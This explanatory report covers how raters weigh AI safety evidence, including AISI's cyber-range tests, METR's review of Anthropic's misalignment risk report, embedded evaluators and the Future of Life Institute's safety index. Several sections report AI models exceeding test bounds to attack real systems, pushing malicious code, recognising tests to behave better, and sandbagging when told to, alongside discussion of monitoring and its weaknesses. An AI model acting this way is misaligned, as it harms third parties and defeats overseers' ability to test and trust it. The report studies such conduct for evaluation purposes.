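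| OpenBSD had the flaw | Anthropic | Anyone able to read the code | OpenBSD's developers, who repaired it | A well-supported example |
| A model found it autonomously | Anthropic | People with access to the model or records of the run | AISLE and Semgrep, but only with other models | Evidence of how much skill an attacker still needs |
| Firefox had 423 security fixes in a month | Mozilla | Outsiders, as far as Mozilla publishes its fixes | The panel cites no one | A rare figure from a user of the models |
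| Task length doubles every four to seven months | METR | Other testers with similar tasks and access to the models | Epoch AI, which analysed the results but did not repeat the tests | A measure of progress in familiar units |

A rater can treat a claim as a finding if outsiders have checked it, no matter who made it first. A claim is provisional if outsiders could check it but haven't. If they can't check it, the rater should report it as the company's claim and not let it raise the company's grade. Evaluators with special access, including government institutes that run their own cyber tests, can sometimes check claims that other outsiders can't.

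The fourth question matters most for claims about danger. A company whose unsupported assurance of safety is ignored loses some credit, which it can earn back with better evidence. But if a rater ignores a true warning that a company's model can break into computers, the rating will understate a serious risk. Such a warning can also be good advertising, so it should not earn the company praise for its technology, but it is a good reason to ask for stricter safeguards. The panel could have kept Anthropic's claims in the box and answered much of Ottenheimer's criticism by adding the words "Anthropic reports that".

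## Reports by evaluators with special access to models

The United Nations panel had to take some of Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview on trust because few outsiders could use the model. A handful of evaluators have better access. They test models before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, or read documents that a company keeps from the public, and then publish part of what they saw. An evidence synthesis, such as the International AI Safety Report, mostly relies on other people's accounts of tests. Evaluators with special access ran or inspected the tests themselves, so there are fewer chances for a finding to be altered in retelling. However, readers usually can't repeat the work, and the company that granted access may control part of what they can read.

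The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly runs its own tests. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, also reviews companies' arguments that their models are safe.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI has tested models since November 2023. For two years it mostly shared the results within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI released its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report draws on tests of more than 30 models. The methods include automatically marked exam questions, simulated computer networks, expert attempts to get round safeguards, and trials that compare people working with and without AI.

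The British government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promises "a clear, authoritative picture" of what leading AI systems can do. It describes the field as a whole, and AISI does not set out to compare specific models or developers. The factsheet's charts mostly track the best result so far, so a model that sets no record does not change them. In a comparison of two models released six months apart, experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards as the other's, at least for some kinds of harmful request. The summary names neither model, though a rater grading companies on safeguards would need to know which they were.

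The main trends are steep:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% success (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified tests of self-replication | 5% (2023) | 60% (2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD holders (2022) | 60% above them (2025) |

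The last row gives the score as a ratio to a human score, as the Stanford AI Index does. The PhD holders scored only 38% on the biology questions, so a model that scored 60% higher than they did still got only about 61%.

In an AISI study, people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol if they used AI rather than the internet alone. The difference in success rates was smaller than that figure may suggest. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's success rate would be 54%, or 2.7 times as high. The result is still stronger evidence of practical help than a model's exam score, because AISI compared two groups of people and checked some protocols in a laboratory.

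AISI also writes in the summary that the length of cyber tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every eight months. In the body, it calls eight months an upper bound, so the real pace may well be faster. The lengths are experts' estimates of how long each task would take a person, and nobody seems to have timed people doing them.

AISI warns that the report is not a forecast and that it may underestimate what models can do. It also withholds the details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check those tests for faulty questions like the ones found in GSM8K and SWE-bench Verified.

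AISI's more recent work is more useful for rating particular models. On its website, AISI reports that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, this gap was six to ten months. The Trends Report had used other organisations' data to put the general gap at four to eight months, so a reader comparing the two reports could easily miss that the cyber gap has narrowed.

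### What the Zero Energy test supports

A cyber range is a simulated network that a model has to attack without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI had left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but Zero Energy has no such route and has stronger defences. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

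GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The test conditions determine how widely these results apply. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes those conditions in the most detail.

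| Condition | What the result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Both Astra models have the necessary skills | Whether customers could get the same help from the public version |
| No security staff were watching | Automated defences alone did not stop the models | Whether the models could avoid detection or do lasting damage on a live network |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | From a foothold inside, the models could reach the goal unaided | Whether they could have broken in from outside |
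| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | The models can defeat this design | How they would do against a typical company, which offers more ways in but more to search |
| Only OpenAI's models took part | Both Astra models are far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on this task | How they compare with other companies' models |

A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty, so twelve successes out of twelve leave the true rate uncertain. More importantly, every run used the same network with the same setup error, so AISI has strong evidence about one target and much weaker evidence about others. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are even weaker evidence, since AISI accepts that the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

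OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level, and AISI considers that its own results support the rating. According to OpenAI, one way for a model to reach this level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI's evidence of novelty and independence is good, because nobody had planted a route or guided the models. Its evidence that they can complete an attack from start to finish is weaker, because although they had no login details, the setup error effectively put them in the position of an attacker who was already inside. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from inside separately.

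Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI and Irregular probably mean different things by "hardened", and neither result refutes the other. Irregular's scores also help with a question that AISI's test could not address, which is how the model would perform against a network with staff watching. On evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. If evasion here means avoiding detection, the newer model had hardly improved at the skill it would most need against such a network. On simulated network attacks, the scores were 100% and 94%, so Irregular's test was nearly saturated and showed little of the difference that AISI found.

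The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, at 5 hours 18 minutes, while the median was 15.4 hours. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares the time taken to pass a test with the time taken to build one, and AISI published no time for human attackers.

AISI tested a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November and published its report on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI says it released the model with tighter safeguards, which AISI's range results do not measure. A rater can use the report to decide how strong the safeguards need to be, but needs other evidence to judge whether they are strong enough.

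### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AISI's network test measured ability, while METR examined the harder question of whether a company's models might do serious damage of their own accord. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as of mid-July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

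Anthropic supports the rating by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that serious undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent the worst outcomes. Any one of these could keep the risk low even if the others were weak.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

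A scorecard that recorded only "external reviewer agrees risk is low" would therefore leave out the most useful part of the review, which is the reason for that judgment. The argument that models are low-risk because their abilities are limited gets weaker with every stronger model. If good training or reliable monitoring had kept the risk low, the same methods might also work on the next model. METR's conclusion about the July models is weak evidence about later ones, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 less than a month after the review.

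The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not test the models or inspect the monitoring system for this review. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

### When the public version looks better

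The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a rater who had carefully read every public page would have formed too favourable a view without being able to tell.

Something similar happened in the same report's section on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public sentence was defensible, because Anthropic thought its estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to two. In its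 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some evidence. An account of how a monitor failed could help somebody evade it, and details of research methods could help competitors. Secrecy can also lower a company's rating if it can't describe its best safeguards. But the examples that are risky to publish will often be embarrassing too, so on balance the public record probably makes companies look better than they are.

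Sometimes the company doesn't have the full record either. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cyber tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Preparing evidence for an outsider seems to have exposed the gap, a benefit of external review that no published finding would show.

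### Models that recognise tests

Full access to the record would still leave a problem with the tests themselves. If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave well for the test and differently elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of the situations it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share q of tests. Testers will then see this rate of misbehaviour:

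observed rate = r × (1 − q)

If r is 20% and the model recognises half of its tests (q = 50%), testers see misbehaviour in 10% of runs. A newer model with the same r that recognises 90% of tests misbehaves in only 2% of runs, so it looks five times safer even though only its ability to recognise tests has changed. A model that had really improved, with r at 4% and q still at 50%, would also produce 2%. Testers can tell these two cases apart only if they know q, and they can't measure q by counting how often a model mentions being tested, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

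In July AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When AISI later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the drop in attacks, so a rater should not yet record it as a safety gain.

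Mistaken beliefs can distort results in the other direction. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to real systems. If a model attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of an exercise, the harm is real, but the attack is not good evidence that the model would knowingly attack a real company.

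Tests of ability are less affected when a model recognises them. A model can hide a skill by failing on purpose, and the Trends Report found that some models could do this when told to, though AISI had no evidence by late 2025 of models doing so unprompted. But recognising a test doesn't let a model fake a skill it lacks, so the successes on Zero Energy stand whether or not the Astra models recognised the test. The value of a clean record on a test of honesty or restraint, however, depends heavily on whether the model treated the situation as real.

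### Who grants access and who can redact

Apollo Research, another evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and much depends on the company's own procedures. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo hoped to do such work itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound for harms that occur before a finished model exists to test.

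Anthropic and OpenAI both moved toward giving outside evaluators special access in autumn 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their reports. However, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

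OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. They publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise.

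| Work | Access | Company's control over the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR's assessment of research speed, November | The internal report and extensive other data from Anthropic | Could redact any non-public information, and did |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
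| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Giving evaluators more access does not always give the public more evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more than they had for the misalignment review, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. On this subject, the best evidence and the most valuable trade secrets largely overlap. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list what it had to leave out, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

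That right to describe the gaps may be the most important term in these agreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right that Apollo negotiated, which lets it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without such a right, readers might not know whether a report is short because the evaluators found little or because the company removed a lot. Raters should look for a statement about any gaps before they give companies credit for external testing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says near the top that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

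Critics doubt that these evaluators are independent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit.

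The objection about authority is hard to answer, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor but an AI company can end an evaluator's access. The objection doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong, and the October review did not read like the work of an evaluator under a company's control. But an evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to avoid offending it, and readers can't see the criticisms it left out. Its critical findings are therefore more convincing than its reassuring ones.

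### What government institutes have agreed

Government institutes have begun to agree on how evaluators should work. Their international network, founded in November 2024, has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement from the network's discussions in 2025. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, say whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its likely performance in normal use, and include estimates of uncertainty. They should check their results, for example by reading transcripts, and describe each test separately. Others should in principle be able to repeat the work.

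AISI's own reports vary in how well they meet these standards. The Trends Report mostly combines results from many tests and leaves out the details of the sensitive ones. The Zero Energy report follows the network's recommendations more closely. It covers a single test, gives the number of runs and discloses the setup error, though outsiders still can't rerun the test.

The points are principles rather than rules, and they don't cover who should grant access or what a company may redact. Members also did not settle how much evaluators should publish about a test when the details could help people reproduce a dangerous ability. For now, each evaluator agrees on these matters with each company, so a rater has to read the terms of each report before comparing their findings.

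## How the Future of Life Institute turns evidence into grades

Most raters have no special access to models and work from what companies publish or agree to tell them. The best-known of their ratings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, gives nine AI companies letter grades for their safety practices. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It first published the index in 2024 and now does so twice a year. In a two-page summary, the institute says it wants to make companies' practices comparable and create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

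The top grade was a C+, for Anthropic. Three companies failed: the American company xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

### From 37 indicators to one score

The institute divides safety into six domains and 37 indicators. Each indicator is a topic, such as watermarking or rewards for reporting flaws, on which its staff collect facts about each company. Risk Assessment has six indicators, Current Harms has nine, and Information Sharing has ten. Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance & Accountability have four each. Existential Safety covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance & Accountability is narrower than it sounds, because three of its four indicators are about whistleblowing.

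The evidence cut-off was 3 June 2026. Staff used system cards, policies, research papers and news reports, and in April they emailed each company a questionnaire. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The staff then arranged the evidence in about 85 pages of grading sheets.

Seven experts volunteered to do the grading, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, who founded the campaign group Encode. Each reviewer gives a company one grade per domain and decides how much each indicator should count. Not every reviewer grades every domain. The sheets define each letter grade. In Risk Assessment, for example, an A requires comprehensive tests and independent review, a C means partial tests with little outside input,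 and an F means no credible assessment.

The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American college scale, where A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0, and a plus or minus changes the number by 0.3. It then averages twice:

domain score = average of the reviewers' grades for that domain

overall score = average of the six domain scores

Suppose four reviewers give a company C+, C, C and D+ for one domain. The domain score is the average, (2.3 + 2.0 + 2.0 + 1.3) / 4, or 1.9. That score makes up a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators the domain has. If reviewers weighted all indicators within a domain equally, an indicator in Existential Safety would affect the overall score two and a half times as much as one in Information Sharing.

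### Results

The last column of the table averages the six printed letters.

| Company | Risk | Harms | Frameworks | Existential | Governance | Information | Published score | From letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 | 1.95 |
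| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Existential Safety was the weakest domain overall, and six companies failed it. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing these risks "sensible but entirely inadequate". Reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) gives an example from Sabina Nong, who led the evidence collection. Anthropic once promised to pause on its own if its models crossed certain thresholds, but now says only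 that it will consider pausing if competitors do too.

The institute's text does not always match its table. The institute gives OpenAI an overall C+ in one place and a C in another. It also writes that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, though the highest grade in the table is a D+. Krishan repeated the C-, so readers should take grades from the table.

### Which ranks are firm

All nine published scores are higher than the printed letters imply, apparently because the institute rounds domain averages down to the nearest letter but calculates the overall score from the unrounded averages. The institute also rounds its overall grades down. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but it gets a C+. OpenAI's 2.28 falls just short of a C+ and gets a C. The published scores are more precise than the letters, and the gap between them is probably not an arithmetic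 error.

Rounding down loses the most information at the bottom of the scale, where an F covers every average from 0 to just under 0.7. If four reviewers give a company D, D-, D- and F, the average is 0.6 and the company gets an F, although only one reviewer failed it.

This explains why Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swap places. Z.ai has three Fs and Alibaba Cloud has two, so counting each F as zero lowers Z.ai's score more. The published order uses more information, but the two companies are only 0.01 apart, which is effectively a tie. Even if all seven reviewers graded a domain, one reviewer changing an F to a D- would raise a company's overall score by about 0.017 (0.7 ÷ 7 ÷ 6).

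The order of the top three companies is much firmer. OpenAI's letter grade is at least as high as Google DeepMind's in every domain, so no reweighting of the letter grades can put Google DeepMind ahead. Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI in five domains, and OpenAI scores higher in Risk Assessment, by less than 0.4 because both have a C+ there. If the other five domains counted equally, Risk Assessment would need more than half of the total weight to put OpenAI first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous summer had the same top three in the same order, with Anthropic at 2.64, OpenAI at 2.10 and Google DeepMind at 1.76.

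Meta's fourth place is fairly firm too. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score higher than Meta only in Current Harms, and neither would overtake it unless that category counted for more than a third of the overall score instead of a sixth.

The order of the next three companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI, also depends on Current Harms. Multiplying a company's published score by six gives its total, and subtracting the range of scores covered by its Current Harms letter gives the total for the other five domains. The average across those five is between about 0.64 and 0.78 for all three companies, which is too close to rank them. xAI is seventh largely because of its F in Current Harms. DeepSeek and Mistral differ by only one letter, also in Current Harms.

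A rank that stays the same when the weights change can still be wrong, because changing the weights doesn't test the grades themselves. Most of the seven reviewers also graded the previous edition, so the order is stable partly because the same people graded both.

### What the institute takes from others

The institute used Arena's rankings from 11 April 2026 to help choose which companies to rate. Arena measures what visitors like in a chatbot, which is adequate for this purpose. DeepSeek was no longer among the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition. The institute also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

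For Safety Frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence, but the institute's reviewers did the scoring. SaferAI is a nonprofit that runs its own ratings. Part of the evidence for Existential Safety came from AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks safety research. The site was last updated in September 2025, so the institute added newer papers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative supported the work on whistleblowing policies.

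Four of the nine Current Harms indicators are outside benchmarks: HELM Safety and AIR-Bench (both on Stanford University leaderboards), TrustLLM (an academic project), and a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety. Meta's current model, Muse Spark, had no scores on any of them, so reviewers had to grade Meta on the other five indicators, which include a jury's finding that the company had misled consumers about children's safety. Meta's D- is therefore not evidence that Muse Spark does badly on safety tests.

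### Following HELM Safety to its source

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five existing tests. Two of them, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, contain harmful requests that a model should refuse. AnthropicRedTeam uses conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers. XSTest also penalises models for refusing harmless requests, and BBQ tests for social bias. Two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, judge the answers on every test except BBQ, which is multiple choice. The final score is the average of the five results, and the best possible score is 1.

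The institute copied the scores on 31 May 2026 and names the model version tested, but gives no test date. The last column excludes BBQ for every model.

| Model | HarmBench | BBQ | Published average | Average without BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max preview (Alibaba) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
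| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview (Google) | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Gemini's score of 0.00 on BBQ can't be a fair measure of bias. Each question has three options, so random guessing would score about 0.33. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed an older Gemini model at 0.96. HELM counts a BBQ answer as right only if it matches the key exactly, so the new model probably gave its answers in a format the grader rejected.

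Gemini's published average of 0.87 is correct only if its zero on BBQ was left out. With the zero included, the average would be 0.70, the second lowest in the table. Leaving it out was sensible, but the BBQ scores for Mistral and DeepSeek were still counted, even though Mistral's 0.14 is also worse than guessing and DeepSeek's earlier model had scored 0.97. Without BBQ, DeepSeek moves above Gemini, and Mistral is no longer last.

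The Future of Life Institute writes that Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse on benchmarks than the other companies. The evidence supports this for Mistral, which had the worst result on HarmBench and on the three other benchmark indicators. It is weaker for DeepSeek, which scored about the same as xAI on AIR-Bench and TrustLLM and was second from last only on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard.

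The HarmBench scores also measure less than the institute suggests. It describes the test as one of "jailbreak resistance", meaning resistance to tricks that get round a model's safeguards. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's data page, *HarmBench*, HELM sends the harmful requests directly, while the original HarmBench wraps them in 16 kinds of attack. Kaiyom and colleagues compared direct requests with one kind of attack and found that scores were on average 25.9% lower under attack. The order of models also changed. Claude 3 Haiku beat GPT-4o mini by 0.91 to 0.85 on direct requests but lost by 0.63 to 0.77 under attack. A score of 0.99 therefore shows that a model refuses direct requests for harm, but is much weaker evidence of how it handles a determined attacker.

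The top three models' scores are within 0.02 of one another, so HELM Safety barely distinguishes them. Kaiyom and colleagues saw signs of saturation in 2024 and wrote that their tests could not be used to designate any model as safe. HELM Safety will not cover future models either. According to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, Stanford CRFM stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on 1 June 2026, the day after the institute copied the scores. The institute will have to replace this indicator or rate companies on old models.

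### Other problems in the grading sheets

The Center for AI Safety's dashboard averages six results, and lower is better. Alibaba's model averaged 56.3 and DeepSeek's 60.2, but Alibaba's had no result for Agent Red Teaming, where DeepSeek's scored 90.9. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes this as a test of resistance to jailbreaking. On the five tests with results for both models, DeepSeek's averaged 54.1, slightly better than Alibaba's 56.3. Alibaba's results on HELM Safety and TrustLLM, but not on the dashboard, justify reviewers' praise for its "stronger than expected" benchmark performance.

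The sheets list Gemini's average score on AIR-Bench as 0.77, but its scores in the test's four categories range from 0.81 to 0.85. An average can't be lower than every score that goes into it, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. AIR-Bench itself also contains some flawed questions.

The watermarking indicator is supposed to record what companies do. For the three Chinese companies, the sheets list "Yes" and cite a national standard that requires labels on AI-generated content. The standard shows that the companies must label this content, but not that they comply. The privacy indicator gives a reason not to assume compliance, since a Chinese government centre had named Z.ai for collecting more user data than people had authorised.

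The sheets also mix model versions, so a company's overall grade does not describe any single model. The evidence on xAI includes a risk assessment of Grok 4.1, fine-tuning safeguards for Grok 4.2, and benchmark scores for Grok 4.3.

None of these problems is likely to change a grade much, because the sheets have 333 combinations of company and indicator and the reviewers know the field. The Future of Life Institute lists an address for corrections on its website. It deserves credit for publishing the sheets, since outsiders could not have found the errors otherwise.

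### What expert judgement adds

A formula based on benchmarks would have left out the most important evidence about xAI. The company's AIR-Bench score rose from 0.40 in the previous edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025) to 0.77. But researchers estimated that its Grok model had produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 depicting children. The reviewers gave xAI an F for Current Harms, which is easy to defend because real harm on this scale matters more than a better score on test questions.

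But reviewers may not apply such judgement evenly. The institute added an indicator for military use in this edition and found that most of the companies were pursuing defence work. It says reviewers explicitly weighed this work only for Anthropic, citing a reported link between its Claude model and an air strike on a school in Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied the link. The company still got the best grade in the domain, but readers can't tell whether reviewers held the others to the same standard.

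Incident records are also hard to compare. OpenAI's record is long and includes several lawsuits over deaths, but ChatGPT has far more users than most of its competitors, and the sheets do not adjust for this. Many of the listed incidents are also allegations that no court has ruled on.

### Objections and the institute's replies

The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public documents, cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It calls this a significant limitation "given the high stakes involved". News reports and outside assessments help, but only where someone has investigated. METR's review of Anthropic shows what public documents can leave out, because the private version of the company's risk report gave a less favourable picture of its monitoring than the public one.

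The institute also often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A company with strict rules that it never publishes may get the same F as a company with no rules. The institute replies that it chose indicators on which it could see meaningful differences. For example, it doesn't grade how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. It also gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law, since Chinese companies tend to follow government standards rather than publish voluntary promises. Even so, reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that no cases of retaliation had been reported.

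Individual grades are confidential, which may help reviewers to be frank about companies they deal with but prevents outsiders from checking how far the reviewers agreed. A domain grade of C could come from six people who all chose C, or from three who chose A and three who chose F. Suppose five reviewers grade a domain and their grades typically differ from the average by 0.7, or about two steps on the scale. The typical error in the average is then 0.7 / √5, or about 0.3, which is a full step. The institute could publish the spread of grades for each domain without revealing who gave which.

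The choice of reviewers is also open to question. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pressed for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. If the panel is unusually worried, it will probably mark every company down but leave their order much the same, making the low grades less reliable than the ranking. A more optimistic panel might have given Anthropic a B, but would probably still have ranked it above Mistral.

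Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern the institute's own activities. One is whether a company answered the questionnaire. The other is whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably reject that statement and still be careful.

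If reviewers counted the ten indicators equally, going from an F to an A on both indicators would add 0.13 to a company's overall score. Answering the questionnaire alone would add 0.07. The 0.07 can't change the top four places, but it would lift Alibaba Cloud above Z.ai and take xAI from 0.65 to about 0.72, just enough for a D-. Answers can also help in other domains by supplying evidence that is not public. The five companies that answered took the top five places. This could be because careful companies are more willing to answer or because answering improves the grade, and the published results are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

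Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the questionnaire was already influencing discussions inside companies, which is part of the index's purpose. But companies that know the questions can also learn to write documents that satisfy them, so a rising grade may partly reflect better documentation.

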